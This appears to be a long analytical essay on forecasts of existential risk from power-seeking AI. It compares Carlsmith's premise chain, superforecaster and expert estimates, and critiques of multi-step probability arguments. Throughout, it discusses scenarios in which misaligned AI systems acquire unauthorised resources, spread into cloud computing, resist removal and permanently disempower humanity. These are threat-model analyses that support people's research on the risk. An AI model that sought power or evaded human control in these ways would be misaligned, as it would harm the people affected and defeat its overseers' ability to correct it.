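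Tarsney questioned whether losing power to AI systems would always be bad. He thought that in some of these scenarios, humans perhaps should have given the systems power but didn't. He gave premise 6 a probability of 80%, while Carlsmith gave it 95%.

### The superforecasters' medians

The superforecasters were more inclined than Carlsmith to accept the first three premises and much less inclined to accept the last three.

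| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 | Log share, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 3.6% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 1.7% |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 50% | 58% | 8.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking with over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 48.5% |
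| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 14.8% |
| **Product of the six** | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | |
| **Direct overall answer** | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | |

The first four medians from May 2023 imply a chance of about 10% that misaligned AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to the 13.5% implied by Carlsmith's figures. Including premise 5 lowers the two estimates to 0.5% and 5.4%, which differ by a factor of ten.

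The group's direct answer for the whole chain was 1%, about five times the product of its medians. One reason is that each median can come from a different person. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions with 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. Both medians are 20%, and they multiply to 4%. But two of the three forecasters' own answers multiply to 18%, so the median of the three products is 18%. With other answers, the product of the medians can be higher than the median product. In September 2022 the superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times the median of their direct answers.

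Some forecasters also gave overall estimates that don't match the product of their six answers. One superforecaster listed as an AI expert gave answers that multiply to 0.4%, but an overall estimate of 15%. People may do this because they distrust the multiplication. The survey included a question about the biases that can make the product of a many-step argument too low. Soares and Lifland object to the argument's multi-step form on partly similar grounds.

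Individual answers also varied widely around the medians. In September 2022, answers to premise 5 ranged from zero to 70%. On premise 4, the median was 13.5% among the ten AI experts and 40% among the eleven non-experts, but the two groups were close on premise 5. Because the groups were so small, this is weak evidence that knowing more about AI makes a forecaster less worried about large accidents.

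### Replacing the answers to premises 4 and 5

In the May 2023 medians, premises 4 and 5 together have a log share of 71%, compared with 45% for Carlsmith. We can test their importance by keeping the superforecasters' other medians and using Carlsmith's 65% and 40% for these two:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.40 ≈ 4.3%

This is about twenty times their original product, 0.2%, and close to his 5.1%. Replacing premise 5 alone would raise the product to 1.7%, and replacing premise 4 alone only to 0.5%. The September 2022 medians give a similar product after both replacements, 5.7%, so the effect doesn't depend on the changes the group made during its debate.

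The superforecasters' product is close to Carlsmith's partly by coincidence, because their higher answers to the first three premises offset their much lower answer to premise 6. If they adopted his 95% for premise 6, their product would be 10.3%, twice his.

If the superforecasters' 25% and 5% for premises 4 and 5 replaced Carlsmith's own probabilities, his total would fall to about 0.25%. With Kokotajlo's 90% and 95%, it would rise to about 17%. The other four probabilities are the same in both calculations, so different views about these two premises alone can change the estimate by a factor of nearly 70.

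As with Carlsmith's own figures, that is only an upper limit on the weight of resource acquisition. Acquisition accounts for all of premise 5's 48.5% log share if a superforecaster puts the premise at 5% purely because they doubt that AI systems can gain resources that people can't take back, but for almost none of it if they doubt only that AI systems could use those resources to take control.

The deadline may matter too, since someone who expects APS systems in the 2060s could think disempowerment is likely eventually but unlikely by 2070. Good Judgment also asked a separate question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these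 gives 2.4%, more than twice their direct answer for power-seeking AI by 2070. The extra 130 years probably explain part of the difference, although the question also had fewer steps and covered a somewhat different outcome.

### Thorstad's doubts about motive and permanence

The same test gives a different result for Thorstad, whose answers multiply to about one in 4.5 million. His 0.1% for premise 3, the difficulty of alignment, has a log share of 45%, slightly more than premises 4 and 5 combined. Adopting Carlsmith's answers to premises 4 and 5 would raise his total to about 0.004%, while adopting only Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 instead would raise it to about 0.009%. Adopting all three would raise it to 1.5%, with much of the remaining doubt coming from his 20% for premise 2.

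He has since set out his objection more fully. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, they will permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

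He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing. An AI system could likewise find power useful and still be unwilling to disempower humanity to get it.

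Thorstad answers the usual reply, that a misaligned system wouldn't have such scruples, by arguing that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that would give it no reason to take over the world. A catastrophe would require much worse misalignment, such as a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values some other goal enough to outweigh it. He argues that the known examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal don't come close to this. In one, a simple game-playing agent that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys instead. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour keeping options open, but Thorstad concludes that their attempt doesn't establish the third claim either.

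Thorstad's evidence about more capable systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that the model understands the objection, but it is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do with a real opportunity to gain power. Thorstad's argument also doesn't fully support his number, because someone can accept that nobody has established the third claim and still give premise 3 much more than 0.1%.

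Carlsmith has conceded part of this. In reply to critics, he agreed that the usefulness of power isn't enough, and that one also has to ask how hard it is to control an AI system's objectives, abilities and circumstances so that seeking power isn't its best option. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he goes further and observes that the classic arguments depend heavily on AI systems being able to take over very easily and in many ways. If a takeover would be difficult, a system has to weigh the benefits of trying against the alternatives, which complicates the case for expecting it to try.

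Thorstad's second low figure, 0.5% for premise 5, reflects doubt that disempowerment would be permanent. If AI systems gained a great deal of money and influence, did enormous damage and later lost what they had gained, premise 5 would be false. Demonstrations that AI agents can pay for their own servers would do little to change his estimate, because they wouldn't be evidence of whether such agents aim to rule the world or could rule it forever. An agent that kept acquiring resources despite serious efforts to train it not to do so would be more relevant to his doubts about alignment.

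### Why Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little

Carlsmith said the superforecasters' results had moved him only somewhat towards lower figures. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, because superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people considering the risk lower than he does. He compared himself with experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger forecasting exercise, who still disagreed with superforecasters after debating them.

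Carlsmith acknowledged reasons to give the superforecasters' results more weight. If higher numbers from them would have made him more confident in his own view, then lower numbers had to make him at least a little less confident. He also allowed that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which is hard to convey in a written argument. This applies especially to premise 5, where Carlsmith and the superforecasters could agree on the obstacles facing an AI system and still disagree about how many it would overcome.

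He was least willing to defer on premise 6, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the gap between his estimate and theirs comes from premises 4 and 5, which are forecasts of what AI systems and people will do.

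## Estimates that divide the argument differently

Carlsmith, the reviewers and the superforecasters all gave probabilities for the same six premises, two of which include resource acquisition as part of a larger step. Other people have divided the argument differently, which can change how much resource acquisition seems to matter even if the overall probability stays the same.

### Carlsmith's shorter and positive versions

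In an appendix, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, partly to check whether using six had pushed his estimate down. He kept his 65% for whether people will be able to build APS systems affordably by 2070. If they can, he gave a 35% chance that safe ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy. If both are true, he gave a 20% chance that deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%, the same as his six-premise estimate.

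The shorter version drops the premise about incentives, so it also covers worlds in which people have little reason to build APS systems. Carlsmith lowered his probability for the alignment premise from 40% to 35% because misaligned systems are less likely to look attractive in those worlds. The total is 4.6%, slightly below the original 5.1%, although it should be at least as high because the shorter argument requires less. The numbers are too rough for the difference to mean much. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise had removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in six premises.

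Resource acquisition now falls under the last premise, along with everything else from the first attempt to gain power to the judgement that the outcome is a catastrophe. That premise has a log share of 52%, and treating it as certain would raise the total to 23%. The shorter argument also no longer requires the system to do a trillion dollars of damage first, so it would cover a system that quietly earned a fortune and used it to take control.

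Carlsmith also reworded both versions positively, so that each premise describes a way to avoid the catastrophe. In the shorter one, he gives 35% to APS systems not being feasible, 65% to alignment not being so hard if they are, and 80% to misaligned systems failing to disempower humanity if it is. Any one of these is enough, so their contributions add up:

35% + (65% × 65%) + (65% × 35% × 80%) ≈ 95%

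The last term is 18 percentage points, about a fifth of the total, so most of the chance of avoiding catastrophe comes from worlds in which misaligned systems never get the opportunity to take over. In the negative version, the same 80% accounts for more than half of why the total is small. The last premise will therefore seem less important to someone who asks what will probably save humanity than to someone who asks what makes the catastrophe unlikely.

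### Katja Grace's probability tree

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, gave her own numbers in an interview for *AI Probability Trees*, a series in which AI experts break their forecasts into steps. Her forecast is for 2040, and "doom" here means that AI agents want things we would consider bad and get them.

| Question | Grace's answer | Running product | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
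| Will AI tools be able to run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff? | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Will AI agents control most resources, including through AI tools? | 70% | 35% | 19.3% |
| Will those agents achieve their goals? | 90% | 31.5% | 5.7% |
| Will most AI-controlled resources serve bad goals? | 50% | 15.8% | 37.5% |

Grace then gave a 25% chance that policy will slow AI down by ten years, and estimated that such a delay would remove 30% of the risk. That lowers the total by 7.5%, to 14.6%.

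The second question comes closest to resource acquisition, but it covers far more than theft or hidden servers. Grace put the chance that AI agents will take power very fast at between 0.1% and 10%. If they don't, she thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that agents much smarter than people would end up with all the power in the long run. This could happen without anyone violating property rights, because the agents are good at their work and people pay them for it. Competition could also force people to use systems they distrust. In her example, companies know that an AI marketing system will do some bad things but can't compete without it.

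Much of Grace's 70% therefore probably comes from power granted to AI. The interviewer got the impression that about 90% of the bad outcomes she had in mind happen slowly. Slow outcomes could still include some unauthorised acquisition, so we can't infer from this how much of the 14.6% depends on it. The question was also vague. One version was about control of most AI tools, another was about control of most resources, and Grace thought of it partly as who would be directing most of the AI's thinking.

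Her last answer was originally 25%, which would have given 7.9% before the adjustment for policy. She raised it to 50% because the results seemed too low. This is a reasonable way to make several judgements consistent, but it means the tree isn't independent evidence for her overall estimate. The log share of the question about goals also depends on which answer she chose to adjust.

### Asking about control before goals

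Carlsmith asks whether systems are misaligned before asking whether they will gain power, while Grace asks about goals last. Reversing the order can change how much weight resource acquisition gets, even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same.

In an invented example, the most capable AI systems have a 40% chance of being misaligned. Misaligned systems have a 30% chance of gaining control of most resources, because people resist them, while aligned systems have an 80% chance, because people willingly give them resources. A forecaster who starts with the systems' goals multiplies 40% by 30% and gets a 12% chance that misaligned systems gain control. Gaining control has a log share of 57% in that estimate.

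Another forecaster with the same beliefs first estimates the overall probability that AI systems gain control. This is 60%, mostly from worlds in which the systems are aligned. If AI systems gain control, there is a 20% chance that they are misaligned. The product is again 12%, but the log share of gaining control has fallen to 24%.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also put control first. In their model, doom means extinction or permanent disempowerment within some chosen period. It requires that AI able to do every economically valuable job arrives, that it takes over, and that its goals are bad from the start or become bad later without correcting themselves:

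P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ that an initially aligned system fails to correct its goals when it should. "Takeover" includes people voluntarily handing decisions to AI to save money or keep up with competitors, so p₂ again combines power that people grant with power that AI seizes.

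Growiec and Prettner made up several sets of probabilities to match well-known p(doom) figures. They warn readers not to attribute the individual probabilities to the people who gave those figures. Three of their sets produce similar totals from very different probabilities. The third column below combines p₃ and p₄, and the last two columns are calculated from their numbers.

| AI arrives | AI takes over | Bad goals, at first or later | Total | Log share of takeover | Total if takeover were certain |
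|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 19% | 41% | 38% |
| 100% | 30% | 65% | 20% | 74% | 65% |
| 100% | 80% | 19% | 15% | 12% | 19% |

Someone who gave only a total, of 15% to 20%, could hold any of these views. Evidence that AI systems can take resources by force could more than triple the second estimate but add only a few percentage points to the third.

### A chain with two chances to solve alignment

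The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog put resource acquisition near the end of his chain. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his numbers in a rebuttal:

- 90% that people eventually build superintelligent AI agents.
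- 30% that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned.
- 30% that more sophisticated alignment methods also fail.
- 40% that people don't catch the dangerous systems and shut them down.
- 80% that the systems are able to kill or otherwise disempower everyone.

The step probabilities multiply to 2.6%, with no end date. Resource acquisition and persistence are part of the last two steps, which together account for 31% of the estimate's logarithm. Making both steps certain would raise the total to 8.1%. The two alignment steps account for 66% of the logarithm. Bentham's Bulldog has little doubt that superintelligent AI could gain enough power if left alone. His doubt is mostly about alignment and, to a lesser extent, about whether people would leave such a system alone.

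Harms objects that the chain omits other routes, including misuse and gradual disempowerment. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of 8%, about three times the result of his whole chain.

### The many-steps objection

Yudkowsky calls the main problem with such chains the "multiple stage fallacy". His best-known example is Nate Silver's election forecast that divided Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and gave him too low a chance. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation, which lists the same weaknesses that Carlsmith acknowledges: forecasters adjust too little for the earlier steps having happened, avoid very high probabilities and leave out other routes.

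Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably took too little account of the earlier stages. Silver would have learned a great deal about Trump from watching him win the first four stages, and it's hard to learn as much from merely supposing that he won them.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares applied this to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Someone who gives each step about 50% to seem reasonably uncertain will get 1.6% from six steps and 12.5% from three. The 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. Rewording the premises positively doesn't help, because someone who gives 50% to each of six ways to survive gets a 98% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the positive versions to counter a different bias, the feeling that it is more virtuous to give low probabilities to whatever claim you are considering.

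Soares also tried both versions himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, then guessed quickly at the six-premise version and got 69%. Part of the difference came from the steps that involve resource acquisition, where his 95% for the last premise of the short version became 90% when he estimated a trillion dollars of damage and disempowerment separately. He considered both totals too low.

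These are only one person's quick guesses, but they suggest that the number of steps doesn't explain most of the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. Splitting the argument lowered Soares's estimate by 8 percentage points, while their answers to the same three premises differ by more than 70. Soares took that gap as a sign of substantial disagreement about AI.

Taking too little account of the earlier steps is the weakness that matters most for resource acquisition. Soares expects few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If he is right, a world where premise 4 holds is probably close to one where premise 5 holds too, and 40% is much too low. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising his estimate for premise 5 for this reason. Raising it to 60%, for example, would have increased his total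 from 5.1% to 7.7%.

### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith's main reply is still that a very short argument can hide how many separate things have to happen. His example is the prediction that a shark will be eating you when lightning strikes you next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks three premises is close to the minimum for the argument about AI. AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to deal with it. Someone can reasonably be uncertain about each for different reasons.

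Carlsmith agrees that the steps may share causes, and thinks a good argument should make those causes explicit. Very rapid AI progress, for example, could make both alignment and correction harder. But he doubts that all the steps are linked. The difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with how soon people build APS systems, although learning that Yudkowsky had been right about one might make Carlsmith trust him more about the other. Carlsmith also doubts that his premises miss more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI, since almost any such catastrophe would involve disempowerment and great damage.

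Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He said that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones, and that businesses do well when they predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage. He admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Businesses, however, can check their estimates against thousands of customers, which nobody can do for AI takeover.

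Bentham's Bulldog adds that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms presses the objection himself, but he shows that dividing an argument can also exaggerate a risk. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superhuman AI in each year of the next century, the chance of surviving all hundred years is only 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of extinction. Middling or careless probabilities lower the estimate for whichever outcome the forecaster splits into steps, which here is survival.

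Some recent work does not rely on a single chain. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list access and persistence as separate conditions for a catastrophe caused by autonomous AI, but they reject using a single multiplication to cover every route and give no probabilities. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents an online tree of many routes, where users can enter their own numbers and see how much each one affects the total. The tree makes it easier to include alternative routes, but users still have to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps in its route.

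### Starting from what safety requires

Soares suggested also writing a chain of conditions for survival. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research community that handles it competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of surviving to 2070. He stressed that these weren't his real numbers. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, so most of the argument would be about whether they are necessary.

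This chain has no step for resource acquisition, so anyone who accepts it is assuming that AI systems will be able to get whatever they need if alignment fails. A person can therefore have a high p(doom) that depends heavily on this assumption without assigning it a probability.

Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, had a related complaint that the six premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular system, or group of systems, is to disempower humanity. He thinks the better question is whether the world will reach a state in which no developer anywhere deploys a system that does. He compares this with board games, where good players think about which positions would put them securely ahead. One such position might be an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with safer AI systems helping to police everyone else. If safety requires something that demanding, very high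 probabilities for some premises may be justified even though they feel overconfident.

The risk of autonomous resource acquisition depends heavily on the number of developers. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing a system that then gains a lasting foothold, the chance that at least one does is 65%. The risks wouldn't be independent, because developers copy each other's methods and depend on many of the same defences. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 10%. A forecaster asked about all developers' systems could easily answer close to 10% by imagining one typical system.

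Carlsmith agreed that the world needs to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems and that he could have emphasised this more. But he thought estimating the chance of a good outcome in general would bring in too many other problems, such as misuse of aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that one can ask which states would be stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe without asking which would be ideal.

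*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) divides the argument into four ways humanity could survive. AI could stop advancing for technical reasons, people could stop developing it, powerful systems could be aligned, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The probability of doom is the probability that all four fail, calculated by multiplying together the probabilities that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. A system that keeps running against people's will mostly counts as a failure of the fourth, because people have not managed to disable it.

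The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that this method gives an upper bound, because the forecaster may overlook some ways to survive. Dung recommends combining it with the lower bound from a chain like Carlsmith's, and treating a lower bound that exceeds the upper one as proof of a mistake. But the bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. Someone who gives each of the four failures 50% gets 6%, which may reflect the same reluctance to use high numbers that Soares criticised. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no reason to favour any answer should assign doom a higher probability than it first seems, because the four failures are related.

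Dung's example of an overlooked way to survive is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and completely outside human control. These systems might stop one another from taking over, much as no single person has been able to conquer the world. AI systems would then have gained and kept resources without the catastrophe happening.

### Splitting one 40% step into three

Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 and then divides it into three parts. Misaligned systems have to acquire resources that nobody authorised, keep them when people try to take them back, and scale them up into permanent control over nearly everyone. The forecaster thinks each part is fairly likely if the earlier ones happen, and gives it 70%:

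70% × 70% × 70% ≈ 34%

If the step to which Carlsmith gives 40% is split into three parts at 70% each, its probability falls to about 34%, and his total falls from 5.1% to 4.4%. The three parts would need about 74% each to match the 40%, and hardly anyone can tell a 70% chance from a 74% chance on a question like this. Six parts at 70% would give only 12%.

The split also makes acquisition look less important. Its log share is now 11%, while the alignment premise, which the forecaster hasn't divided, has 29%. If the forecaster also divided alignment into three parts, each part would have a share smaller than 29%.

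The forecaster should also ask whether the second and third 70% adequately reflect the first. If systems have acquired resources despite their developers' defences, the systems are probably more capable, or the defences weaker, than the forecaster expected. If that raised the chance of keeping the resources to 80% and the chance of then scaling them up to 90%, the product of the three would be about 50% and Carlsmith's total would rise to 6.5%. Someone who estimates 40% directly but gets 50% by multiplying the steps has to change at least one of the numbers, though the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

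## Tournaments and expert panels that ask only about the outcome

The organisers of the largest forecasting exercises ask people how likely a catastrophe is without requiring them to say how it would happen. As with Growiec and Prettner's sets of probabilities, two forecasters can give the same total probability but disagree completely about how much of it depends on AI systems gaining a lasting foothold without authorisation.

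A total does set a ceiling, though. The chance that AI systems gain a foothold and a catastrophe follows can't be higher than the chance of the catastrophe, so

P(D | S) ≤ P(D) ÷ P(S)

Someone who gives catastrophe a 3% chance and a foothold a 50% chance can't, without contradicting themselves, give catastrophe more than a 6% chance if a foothold occurs. We can learn a little more when the same people forecast several outcomes, or one outcome under different conditions.

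### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and domain experts, forecast threats including nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and then revised their answers in teams over four stages. It will be a long time before anyone can check a forecast for 2100, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer. It also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations.

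Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| AI causes | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death of over 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or a population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
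| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is a quarter of their median for mass death, and the superforecasters' is less than a fifth, so both groups evidently expect most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. Neither question covers disempowerment without mass death, even though an AI that acquires stolen money and hidden servers seems more likely to disempower people than to kill 800 million of them.

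After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. If we treat each group as one forecaster and assume that AI can't cause extinction by 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070, doubt about its arrival has a log share of

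log (0.225 ÷ 1) ÷ log 0.00225 ≈ 24%

for the superforecasters and 28% for the experts. The other three-quarters or so covers everything that has to happen after AGI arrives, including misalignment, resource acquisition and the killing itself. This is a rough calculation, partly because the follow-up question was about human extinction and didn't specify AI as the cause.

### What the teams wrote about physical means

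Each team summarised its members' arguments, and resources came up in those for and against AI causing extinction. The most common argument against it was logistical. One team wrote that finding and killing all but 5,000 people would take enormous resources, so an AI system would have to be aiming specifically at extinction. Others pointed to people in remote places who would pose no threat to the AI.

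Another team expected the United States, Russia, China and other military powers to attack an AI system before it finished gaining control of chip supply chains, mining and robot manufacturing. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about blockades and missiles, and it assumes that the system needs its own industrial base before it can do without people. A third team doubted that an AI system could make a sufficiently deadly pathogen, because that would take a lot of laboratory work and perhaps the cooperation of the intended victims.

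People who gave higher probabilities tended to describe scenarios that required less hardware. One argument was that an AI system could spread into the large amount of cloud computing that already exists, then improve its software to get more out of the same machines. In another, the system gains resources by hacking or manipulation and uses them to become more capable, which helps it gain more. One team thought control of the logistics chain would be enough to do major harm, given how much disruption Covid had caused.

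Some teams also disagreed about whether people would voluntarily hand power to AI. Several forecasters expected humans to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and other critical systems. Others expected people to give it control because doing so would be more efficient, or because armies would want faster decisions.

These reasons suggest that many of the sceptics doubted that AI could go from computers to factories and weapons more than they doubted that it could get computers. If so, a demonstration that an AI agent can pay for its own servers would have changed their estimates only slightly. But the teams didn't attach probabilities to their reasons, so we can't tell how much any of them contributed to the 0.38% or the 3%.

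Some participants complained about careless answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than by 2050. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

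The biggest surprise was in mathematics, where AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

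Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the superforecasters' errors about AI progress don't show that their extinction estimate was also too low. Underestimating the speed of AI progress also can't explain most of the superforecasters' optimism, since their median was only 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070. Still, people who underestimated what AI could do in mathematics may also have underestimated how well it could hack or make money. The resolved AI questions don't test this, because they were about benchmarks and other measures of progress.

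### Three questions for AI researchers

The survey by Katja Grace and colleagues came closer to asking about a mechanism. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part, and each person who reached the extinction questions got one of three versions at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results:

| What causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
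|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second version has the highest median, although it covers only some of the ways the first could come true, so a consistent person could never give it a higher probability than the first. Different people answered each version, so no individual has to be inconsistent. But dividing the second median by the first gives 200%, so the medians can't show how much of the risk comes from loss of control.

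The gap is also smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more of them choose 10%. The share answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, which could plausibly be chance. Naming a cause may also have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Even if the medians were consistent, the second version wouldn't isolate autonomous resource acquisition, because people can also lose control of AI systems after giving them too much power.

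Two other answers are more direct evidence of what the researchers doubted. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. The researchers also rated eleven worrying scenarios, and the one in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions came second to last. Many apparently doubted that AI systems would try to gain power at all, let alone succeed. But they answered in 2023, when AI agents could do much less on their own.

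Critics have suggested that worried researchers were more likely to take the survey. Grace, in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This answers the criticism well, but it also suggests that many respondents had hardly considered how a catastrophe would happen, which makes the median less informative about mechanisms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, likewise found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

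Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers remain the latest published.

One remedy is to ask about the cause as well. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the researchers' general question and had each choose the most likely cause from four categories. Almost all chose loss of control. Models are trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about AI escaping control, so their answers are weak evidence about the actual risk. A survey of humans could use the same design, preferably with separate categories for power that AI systems seize and power that people give them.

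### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, known as LEAP, of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth wave of questions, open from May 19 to June 10, 2026, included the tournament's measure of catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities that AI causes one:

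| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid scenario, and is a capable assistant in the slow one. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% in 2022 without assuming rapid progress, but they were a different and much smaller group, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

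Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert thinks there is a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe this century. Most of that confidence must come from what they expect to happen after very capable AI exists. If the same expert thought AI systems had a 50% chance of gaining a lasting foothold in that scenario, they could put the chance of a foothold leading to mass death at 20% at most, and lower if they attributed some of the remaining 10% risk to war or misuse.

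In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, because some expected earlier disasters to prompt protective laws. Carlsmith's reviewers were similarly divided over warning shots.

The forecasters also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who attributed a higher share argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. On that view, the 10% could include a war or pandemic that AI contributed to without acquiring anything for itself.

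The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

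An AI system doesn't need its own money or servers to cause an infrastructure error or to carry out a cyberattack that people order. AI systems that fund themselves or resist removal don't appear in the institute's published highlights, either among these events or among the forecasters' reasons. This is only weak evidence that the panel dismisses the possibility, since highlights leave out most of what people wrote. Ordinary accidents are also the most likely way to reach 50 deaths, but they could hardly kill 800 million people.

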